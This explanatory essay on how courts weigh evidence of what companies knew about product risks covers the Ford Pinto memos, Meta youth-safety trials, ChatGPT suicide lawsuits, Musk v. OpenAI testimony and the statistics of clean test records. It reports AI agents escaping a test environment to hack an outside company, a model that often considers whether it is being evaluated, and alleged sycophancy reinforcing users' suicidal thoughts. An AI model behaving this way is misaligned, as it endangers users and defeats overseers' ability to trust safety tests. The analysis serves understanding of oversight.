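Lawyers also choose which documents to show. Suppose the pump maker hands over two million messages, and that even at a careful company one message in 50,000 sounds damning out of context. The patient's lawyers could then read about 40 such messages aloud even if the company had been careful, so these messages are weak evidence of carelessness. A memo that gives decision-makers a measured failure rate and gets no response is stronger evidence, because it should be much rarer at a careful company.

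### The two Ford documents

The Ford Pinto case is the most famous example of a company's own documents counting against it, though popular accounts usually cite the wrong document. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured, and the fire fatally burned Gray and severely injured her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

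Ford had crash-tested Pinto prototypes and two production cars. When a moving barrier hit prototypes from behind at 21 miles per hour, it drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. A production car also leaked fuel at that speed. In April 1971, Ford engineers presented a financial review at a meeting that included vice-presidents. The review recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to fit tank protection that cost $4 to $8 a car. Ford argued that the trial judge should have excluded the review as irrelevant and prejudicial. The Court of Appeal disagreed because jurors could reasonably infer from it that managers knew of a cheap fix and put it off to save money.

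The document known as "the Pinto memo" is different from the one most people who have heard of it imagine. *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) said that Ford had delayed improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, found them unprofitable. The analysis exists. In it, Ford estimated that changes to 12.5 million vehicles, at $11 each, would cost about $137 million. They would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total benefit of about $49.5 million.

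*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz, re-examined the trial record and found that Ford's cost-benefit analysis did not show the company trading lives for money when it designed the Pinto. According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the analysis covered rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end crashes. It did not compare the cost of a redesign with the cost of lawsuits, and Ford put a value on life because federal regulators did.

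| | Financial review, 1971 | Rollover analysis, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Ford engineers | Two members of Ford's safety staff |
| Intended readers | Ford's vice-presidents | Federal regulators |
| Subject | Protecting fuel tanks in Ford cars | Fuel leaks in rollovers, across all manufacturers |
| Timing | Six months before Ford built Gray's car | The year after the crash |
| Use | Advice to delay the changes | Support for Ford's objection to a proposed rule |

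The 1973 analysis could not have influenced a car that Ford built in October 1971. It is at most evidence of how Ford was willing to argue about safety. The 1971 review is much stronger evidence, but it also came after the Pinto had gone on sale, so it is more relevant to the decision to keep building the car unchanged than to the original design.

Schwartz thought it plausible that Ford rejected a stronger bumper, a smoother axle housing and extra bracing because of their cost, knowing that this would increase the chance of deaths. The evidence suggested that the three changes together would have cost about $9 a car. He also warned against treating the appeal court's account as neutral history, because Ford had lost at trial and the judges had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. They described an impact at 28 to 37 miles per hour and did not mention Ford's evidence that the other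 car was going faster than 50. The plaintiffs accepted that even a state-of-the-art fuel system could fail at that speed.

Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in 1978 when a van hit their 1973 Pinto. The judge excluded most of Ford's internal documents from evidence because they concerned earlier model years, and the jury acquitted the company in 1980.

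### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Social media companies constantly measure and study their users, which gives plaintiffs more internal research than Grimshaw had. In the first of a series of test trials in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley at trial, said that YouTube and Instagram had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, as defendants.

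For each company, jurors had to decide:

- whether it was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether this was a substantial factor in harming Kaley;
- whether it knew or should have known that the platform was dangerous to minors, and failed to warn of the danger adequately;
- whether it acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which California requires for punitive damages.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found against both companies by ten votes to two. A civil verdict in California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages.

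These answers establish different levels of knowledge. A yes to "knew or should have known" could mean only that the companies should have known of the danger. The punitive award required stronger proof of worse conduct, so it comes closer to a finding that they did know.

Kaley's lawyers showed the jury an internal chat in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and called the company's staff "basically pushers". The remark is weak evidence by the test above because it identifies no feature or measured effect, and the writer may have been joking. The lawyers also showed a 2018 document that discussed bringing in "tweens" as a way of winning teenage users. It is evidence of why Meta might tolerate a risk to children, but it does not show that Meta knew of one.

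Kaley's lawyers told jurors that Project Myst, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, had found that parental supervision made little difference to compulsive use, and that teenagers who had been through stressful events were especially vulnerable. If so, Meta had reason to doubt that parental controls were an adequate safeguard. But a survey can find that distress and heavy use occur together without showing which causes the other. Kaley joined Instagram in about 2015, so later research is relevant only to what Meta did after it had the results.

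Meta has long accused its opponents of cherry-picking quotations from its files. Rules of evidence offer a partial remedy, since a party can usually insist that jurors see the rest of a document or conversation. This works well when a quoted chat is missing a reply, but less well when the missing context is several years of other research.

The companies also disputed causation. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short-video feed. Even a perfect internal study of teenagers in general would not show what Instagram did to Kaley, so jurors had to rely on her history and the experts. The jurors did not have to find that social media was the only or main cause.

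The judge had told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. Documents about endless feeds, autoplay and notifications were therefore more useful to her lawyers than documents about harmful posts. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of content. Meta expects an appeal court to overturn the ruling, and Google also plans to appeal.

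### New Mexico v. Meta

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and misled the public about the risks to young users, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The state had accused the company of hiding what it knew about mental harm and child sexual exploitation. Internal documents are especially useful in a case like this because the state can compare what employees wrote with what the company told the public.

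ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that the state relied on internal documents, former employees and experts. The records it obtained included a 2019 chat about Meta's plan to encrypt messages so that the company could no longer read them. Monika Bickert, the head of content policy, called the plan "so irresponsible". Staff estimated that encryption would greatly reduce the number of child-abuse reports Meta could make.

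This chat is much stronger evidence than the "pushers" chat under the five-part test. A senior employee responsible for the subject warned of a specific danger years before Meta encrypted Messenger by default in 2023. The dispute is about how Meta responded. Meta says the concerns led it to build new safety features before the change. If those features worked, the chat is evidence that the company listened to its staff.

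Jurors imposed the maximum penalty on Meta, $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. The statute allows these penalties only for wilful violations, so the award depends on a finding of wilfulness. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) describes the jury as finding that Meta "knowingly" harmed children. But New Mexico's courts have held that a company can make a misleading statement "knowingly" if reasonable diligence would have revealed that it was misleading. The finding of wilfulness is therefore better evidence of what jurors thought Meta was aware of.

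In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase of the case without a jury. He ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an interference with the rights of the community at large, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and safeguards for AI chatbots.

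The New Mexico judge held that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Judge Kuhl had allowed damages for harm from similar features, so a company may have to pay for a design that a court will not order it to change. Meta said it would appeal the verdict and the August ruling. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate New Mexico case about data privacy.

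### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Plaintiffs are now using the same approach against AI companies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement and cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

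In 2024, a year before the suit, The Washington Post published employees' accounts of a rushed test. OpenAI said then that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company denies responsibility for Adam's death, and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

Even if the Raines prove that OpenAI shortened the tests, that would not prove it knew ChatGPT could encourage suicide. Staff's reasons for wanting more time matter a great deal. If a request for more time mentioned self-harm in long conversations, it would be powerful evidence of that knowledge. A general complaint about the schedule would mainly support a claim of negligence.

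OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The statement is specific, but OpenAI made it four months after Adam died, so the Raines would need earlier records to show when the company first noticed the problem.

Their case is one of twelve that a California court has coordinated in San Francisco so that one judge can handle shared questions. The motion for coordination discussed eight cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the cases share an allegation that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, and that its "sycophantic design" reinforced users' delusions and suicidal thoughts. Mondaq's *How Generative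 AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that coordination does not address the merits.

The public record of these cases still consists mostly of complaints, motions and legal arguments. It contains nothing comparable to Ford's 1971 review or the Meta research, so the claims about testing remain allegations. Companies can also use discovery to request information from plaintiffs. In October 2025 the Raines' lawyers objected after OpenAI asked for a list of people who had attended Adam's memorial service.

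IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three more suits against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. State attorneys general are taking an approach closer to New Mexico's. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The most useful document for these claims would be one in which an employee contradicted a specific safety claim before OpenAI published it.

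### Public warnings as evidence

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits have tried to prove that AI companies knew about safety risks without waiting for discovery. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

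Much of the evidence cited by the advocacy groups suing AI companies comes from company leaders' public statements. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* gives two examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a filing to securities regulators in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

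Statements like these avoid some of the usual problems of proof. A chief executive speaks for the company, so Amodei's estimate should count as an admission even under California's narrower rule. But it counts only against Anthropic and does not show what Google or Meta believed. Musk's remark is harder to use against SpaceX, which had no AI division in 2023.

The warnings are so general that they are hard to use as evidence. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of a technology, including what rival companies and governments might do with it. It does not identify a model, a fault or a way people could get hurt. The securities filing has a further weakness as evidence of belief, because companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from investors who might later say that they hid something.

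In the copyright case *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court considered a law that protects website operators unless they know of infringing material. YouTube employees had estimated that most of what people watched on the site was copyrighted. The court held that these estimates alone could not prove knowledge of particular infringing clips, but that emails about identifiable clips might. If a court applied similar reasoning to *Raine*, warnings from OpenAI's leaders as general as Amodei's would not prove that they knew ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations.

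A company can be negligent without knowing about a fault if it should have known. If the pump maker's chief executive had predicted that dosing software would one day kill someone, the prediction would not prove that anyone knew about the pump's fault in hot weather. But jurors could fairly ask why the company had not tested the pump in a hot room. The prediction would strengthen the argument that reasonable care required a search for specific faults, and so support a finding of constructive knowledge.

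The nonprofits also rely on more specific evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a post on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that, without adequate controls, agents could now work around technical restrictions and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. The post gave OpenAI notice of an actual failure in its own systems before any later release, so what the company did next matters more than the post. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

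The nonprofits are asking for a halt, not compensation, so they may not need to prove knowledge of a specific defect. But they do need to connect the general danger to what the defendants would do next. In Hand's formula, the relevant probability is how much a halt would reduce the risk, which may be far smaller than the whole risk. If one company's stopping would cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 24.9%, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. With billions of lives at stake, even this could justify a very expensive precaution. An order against five companies might reduce the risk by more, or by less if developers abroad took their place. Amodei's one-in-four estimate does not help a judge decide which is more likely.

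## Testimony from insiders, executives and company representatives

Email records can show that the insulin pump engineer sent a memo to the head of product, but not whether the head of product read it or what they said about it in person. Lawyers fill these gaps by questioning people under oath, either at trial or earlier in a deposition, a recorded session that lawyers for both sides attend. In the pump case, they could question the engineer, who has since left the company; the head of product, who still works there; and a representative the company picks to speak for it.

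### What a former employee can prove

In federal court, an ordinary witness must have personal knowledge of what they describe, meaning they saw, heard or did it themselves. An engineer can testify about running sensor tests, emailing the results to the head of product and getting a reply about the launch date. But the engineer cannot testify that the chief executive knew about the results unless the engineer was present when the chief executive heard about them, or saw a message showing that the chief executive knew.

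The hearsay rule limits what the engineer can repeat in court. The engineer might testify that a colleague in the product team said the board had discussed the sensor. Under the same rule that admits an employee's memo, the patient's lawyers could probably use that remark against the company if its subject fell within the colleague's job. An office rumour with no known source would not qualify, because nobody could show that its subject fell within the speaker's job. The rule also would not cover criticism of the pump that the engineer made in a podcast a year after leaving the company, so the lawyers would need the engineer to testify about the pump directly.

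Under Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a lay witness, meaning anyone not testifying as an expert, may give an opinion only if it rests on what they perceived, helps the jury and does not depend on specialised knowledge. The engineer could say that the head of product seemed alarmed, but the court might have to accept the engineer as an expert before hearing them explain why the dosing software misreads heat. The distinction is less clear for technical staff, because courts often let employees draw on what they learned in their own jobs.

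A former employee is most useful for proving that the company had notice of a risk. An engineer who testifies "I sent them these figures on 3 May" knows this first-hand, and it matters even if the figures later turned out to be wrong.

### Executives and representatives

The head of product can testify about the decision itself. The patient's lawyers can call them as a hostile witness, ask leading questions and confront them with earlier statements. If the head of product told a trade magazine in June that the pump had never given an overdose, but had answered a complaint about one in May, that complaint would damage their credibility and be evidence that the company misled buyers. A complaint that arrived in July would not show that the June statement was dishonest.

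Executives often testify that they do not remember. An email in their inbox cannot disprove this, although jurors may disbelieve them. Many courts shield the most senior executives from depositions unless they have first-hand knowledge that others lack, so plaintiffs may need evidence of a chief executive's involvement before they can question the executive about it.

Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff question the company itself. The plaintiff sends a list of topics, and the company chooses one or more people to answer. They must testify about everything "known or reasonably available" to the company on those topics, so the company has to prepare them, if necessary by having them read its files and talk to its staff. In *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Southern Union* (1993), a federal appeals court held that sending someone who knows nothing about the topics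 can amount to not appearing.

Deposing a company representative gives plaintiffs a way to gather scattered facts. In the earlier Arizona example, the designer, the programmer and the sales clerk each knew one part of the danger. If the plaintiffs listed the right topics, the representative would have to collect all three facts. But the answers would show only what the company could work out while preparing for the deposition. To prove that anyone had connected the facts before the patient collapsed, the lawyers would have to ask who knew each one, and since when.

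A company representative's answers count as evidence against the company, but most courts let the company explain or contradict them later. Some judges don't allow this if the representative claimed to have no information on a subject and the company then presents some at trial.

### How cross-examination tests a witness

Opposing lawyers usually begin by questioning a witness's motives. A former employee may resent being fired, work for a competitor or hope for a reward under a whistleblower law, while a current executive may own shares and want to keep a job. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Abel* (1984) that proof of bias is almost always relevant. Bias gives jurors a reason to doubt a witness's memory or judgment, but it does little to weaken testimony that a document from the time confirms.

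A former employee's departure date limits what they can know. If the pump engineer left in March and the company ran a second test in April, the engineer cannot say what managers believed at the May launch. The timing of the witness's first complaint also matters, because a warning written before any quarrel with the company is harder to attribute to resentment than one first made afterwards.

The most effective question to ask a witness is often "How do you know that?" It separates what the witness saw from what they heard from colleagues and what they later concluded. Insiders tend to mix the three, especially when they talk about a company's culture.

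### Béjar's evidence against Meta

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented it for a coalition of 29 states. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young users, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13 in breach of federal privacy law. Meta denied the allegations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would decide the case, and the jury's verdict would be only advisory.

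The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Meta from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study the well-being of teenagers on Instagram. According to the National Law Review (2026), he testified that Meta's internal research found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. He had told a Senate committee in 2023 about one such survey, in which about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

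A gap between internal and public figures does not prove deception, because the two may measure different things. Meta's public reports estimate what share of views are of posts that break its rules, whereas a survey asks people what happened to them. Suppose one view in 2,000 is of an abusive post, and each teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. The public figure would be 0.05%, yet about 63% of teenagers would see at least one abusive post each week. Both figures would be accurate, so a court would have to decide whether the public figure alone would mislead parents about what their children were likely to see.

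Béjar also testified that he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about his safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). He was responding to Zuckerberg's public rejection, in October 2021, of a claim by another whistleblower, Frances Haugen, that Meta put profit before children's safety. This is the strongest kind of insider testimony, because Béjar knew first-hand what he had sent and to whom. It is evidence that Zuckerberg had notice from the date of the email, but not of what he knew earlier.

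Other parts of Béjar's testimony were closer to opinion. He said that Meta had technology to flag potentially millions of users who might be under 13 but took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach because this would be more profitable in the long run. An engineering director could well know that the technology existed, but it is much harder for him to know why other people chose not to use it. An email from one of them would be better evidence of their reasons. He also told the court that "You just cannot trust Mark Zuckerberg with kids", which is a judgment of character and doesn't prove anything about a particular decision.

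Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, focused on the limits of Béjar's knowledge. Béjar agreed that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period at Meta, and that as an outside contractor he lacked access to some resources. These concessions weaken his account of Zuckerberg's priorities in those years much more than his account of the surveys or the email. He also agreed that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of them well qualified. This is evidence against total indifference to safety, but it is consistent with his claim that Meta changed its products only when Zuckerberg ordered it.

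Stekloff also asked Béjar about his daughter, who received misogynistic comments on Instagram as a teenager. Béjar acknowledged that he had not foreseen the harm when he helped her set up her account, which she still has. Meta could argue that the danger was not obvious if a safety specialist missed it. The states could reply that he missed it because Meta had not told users about it.

Béjar has been a key witness against Meta at four trials. The company's lawyers can compare his latest answers with earlier transcripts, but he is still only one source. The states also played recorded testimony from Elena Davis, a Meta researcher, who read from her own report that the company could give Facebook "less potential to be habit-forming". Her testimony added evidence that Béjar's could not, from someone who had studied the question for Meta and written down a remedy.

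### Mosseri and the 1.8%

On 25 August the states called Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and questioned him about "Take a Break", a feature he had promoted in public that reminds users to close the app. An internal document that the judge had admitted into evidence showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the states accused him of promoting it when very few teenagers used it.

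Low use limited what "Take a Break" could achieve. Even if the feature halved the time each user spent on Instagram, and those users were otherwise typical, it would cut teenagers' total time by only 0.9%. The low use also supports Béjar's opinion that the feature was "designed to fail", since teenagers had to switch it on and could easily ignore the reminders. But it does not show that anyone at Meta wanted the feature to fail.

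For a claim of deception, the wording and date of Mosseri's statements are as important as the percentage of teenagers who use Instagram's reminder. He could truthfully tell parents that Instagram offers the reminder even if few teenagers use it, but telling them that it keeps teenagers' use under control would be misleading if he had already seen that percentage. Mosseri defended Meta's record on child safety and privacy. The trial ended the day after his testimony began, so the judge never ruled on whether his statements were misleading. Zuckerberg, whom the states had expected to question, did not testify.

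### Why the settlement is not a finding

Meta and the states announced a settlement on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved it within hours (Michigan Public, 2026). *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a wider group of 51 attorneys general joined the deal.

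The $17 billion figure is a maximum. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026) puts the expected payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, mainly that other platforms accept similar safety duties and also make payments. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* names those platforms as YouTube and TikTok.

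The judge did not have to believe the states' witnesses to approve the agreement. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which the states and Meta filed, she had to decide whether the agreement was fair, reasonable and equitable, and whether it violated the law or public policy. That required looking at how the parties negotiated and whether the terms fit the claims, but not at whether the allegations were true. In the same motion, Meta maintained that its actions had been reasonable and lawful at all times. The agreement states that it is not an admission and does not set a standard of care.

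The attorneys general have used stronger language. Jay Jones of Virginia said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years, though this is the claim of one party to the case.

The size of the payment also doesn't show how likely Meta thought it was to lose. Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely if not impossible. If the realistic worst case was $100 billion, paying $17.1 billion to avoid it would make financial sense if the chance of losing was above about 17%. A company might also pay more to spare its chief executive from testifying or to end years of litigation.

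The terms may matter more as a source of future evidence than for judging Meta's past conduct. Meta must give an independent auditor broad access to information, and the auditor can communicate directly with the attorneys general. The auditor will report on whether the new protections, including a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, work. If a report identifies a failure, Meta will find it very hard to claim later that it did not know. The court order also bans false, misleading or deceptive statements about safety features. The National Law Review notes that attorneys general can enforce this ban without proving a separate breach of consumer law. A future dispute like the one over "Take a Break" would therefore depend on what Meta said and what its own figures showed.

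Florida did not join the settlement and plans to go to trial, and the settlement does not resolve the claims of individuals and school districts. Plaintiffs in those cases may be able to reuse some of the testimony. They can offer Mosseri's answers against Meta as the company's own statements because he runs Instagram for it, but they would usually have to call Béjar to testify again, since he left years ago.

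### Musk v. OpenAI

Three months earlier Judge Gonzalez Rogers had presided over another trial in which insiders testified about safety, although the court was not asked to rule on it. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission by building a for-profit business. He wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm and both men removed from their posts.

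AP reported that before the jurors arrived, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Evidence about safety was relevant only to whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A witness could help Musk by showing that the company had cut back its safety work, even if nobody had been harmed.

Former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that the company dissolved both her AGI Readiness Team and the Superalignment Team, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. The Superalignment Team worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI offered team members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and left. She said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission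 without such work.

Campbell could testify firsthand about her team's closure and what the company had offered her. Her view of what the mission required was an opinion, though it was based on years inside the company. The closures do not establish that OpenAI ignored a known danger, because a company can move safety work to other teams. To show that the work had stopped, Musk's lawyers would have needed evidence of what those teams did afterwards.

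She also described how Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful. Her evidence could support an argument that OpenAI's controls were weak, but it gives little support to a claim that the company knowingly released something dangerous.

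On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. This was weak evidence because Campbell had worked at OpenAI, not xAI, and the comparison did not show whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until she resigned in November 2023, testified in a video deposition. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and described resistance to oversight and repeated crises. McCauley had first-hand knowledge of the board's doubts, which help explain why it briefly fired Altman that month. Some of her evidence, such as reports of a "toxic culture", came from other people, so it showed what the directors had heard but was much weaker proof that the reports were true.

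*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She could testify directly to what Altman had told her, but the lawyers' own records would be better evidence of what they had advised, unless those records were privileged.

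OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt also tested Musk's motives. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes hours of questions implying that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in control. When Musk said that running an AI company for profit created "some safety risk", Savitt asked whether xAI had the same risk, and Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The answer damaged his image as a disinterested advocate for safety, but a competitor with mixed motives can still be right about what OpenAI did.

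This testimony did not decide the case, which depended on what Musk, the plaintiff, knew and when. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report the jury's finding that he was aware as early as 2021 of the conduct he complained about.

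The jurors answered only the questions about these time limits, according to The Decoder (2026), so they made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, neglected safety or misled its board. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

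The transcripts may still help people suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT decide whom to question and which records to request. Adam Raine's parents, who allege that the company rushed GPT-4o through testing, could ask for the Deployment Safety Board's files on that model. A jury could not learn what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o from Campbell's account, because it concerns a different release.

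## Tests that were run, tests that were skipped

Suppose the insulin pump maker's files show that its dosing software delivered 10,000 doses in a trial, none of them dangerous. The company will tell jurors that it had good reason to think the pump was safe. How much the trial proves depends on its size and how closely it resembled the way patients use the pump.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that any one dose is dangerous, and assume the doses are independent. The chance of n safe doses in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean trial, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

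(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without the complication can say with 95% confidence only that its risk is below about 3%.

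For the pump's 10,000 clean doses, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous doses is 0.03%. If patients take 10 million doses a day, that is an upper bound of 3,000 dangerous doses a day, though the true number could be zero. But a pump that gave 700 dangerous doses a day would pass the same trial about half the time. To show that the rate was below one in ten million, the company would need 30 million clean doses.

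Rare disasters are even harder to test for. In the earlier example of Hand's formula, a $2 million cut-off was worth its cost if P, the chance of a mass overdose, was above 1 in 500. If P is the risk from a single software update, the company would need about 1,500 updates without a disaster to show that P was below 1 in 500. At one update a month, that would take 125 years.

A clean trial is better evidence of what managers believed than of whether the pump was safe. A manager who read "10,000 doses, no failures" could sincerely think the pump was safe, which counts against recklessness. That defence weakens if the company's statistician had pointed out in an attached note that the result was compatible with 3,000 dangerous doses a day.

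### When use differs from testing

The rule assumes independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* sets out. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

If the 10,000 doses went to only 20 patients, they were not independent tests. A fault that depends on a patient's body chemistry would show up repeatedly in one of those patients or not at all, so for that fault the trial is closer to 20 observations than to 10,000. Testers may also record a failure as a success if they cannot recognise it. A dose that is slightly too large may look normal on the day and harm the patient months later.

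The probability of a dangerous dose also depends on the conditions. Suppose the pump never fails in a cool clinic but gives a dangerous dose 1% of the time in hot weather, and 5% of real doses are taken in hot weather. The overall rate is then 0.05%, or 5,000 dangerous doses a day, well above the supposed maximum of 3,000. A larger trial in the same clinic would lower the calculated maximum without reducing the real danger. Opposing lawyers therefore gain more by asking where and on whom the company tested than by arguing about the number of trials.

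### AI models that suspect a test

Testing a recent AI model can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines new models before release and published some of its results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

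Suppose Anthropic offered 10,000 clean runs of a test like that as proof of safety. In about 9,600 of them, the model would have considered that it might be in a test. If it behaves differently when it doesn't consider this, only the other 400 runs are informative about ordinary use. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.75% instead of 0.03%, which is up to 75,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. The bound may need to be higher still, because a model can register that it is in a test without writing it down.

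The 96% does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. Anthropic's own audits come closer to answering that question. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's figure that 43% of audit transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness shaping a choice the model made, but objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

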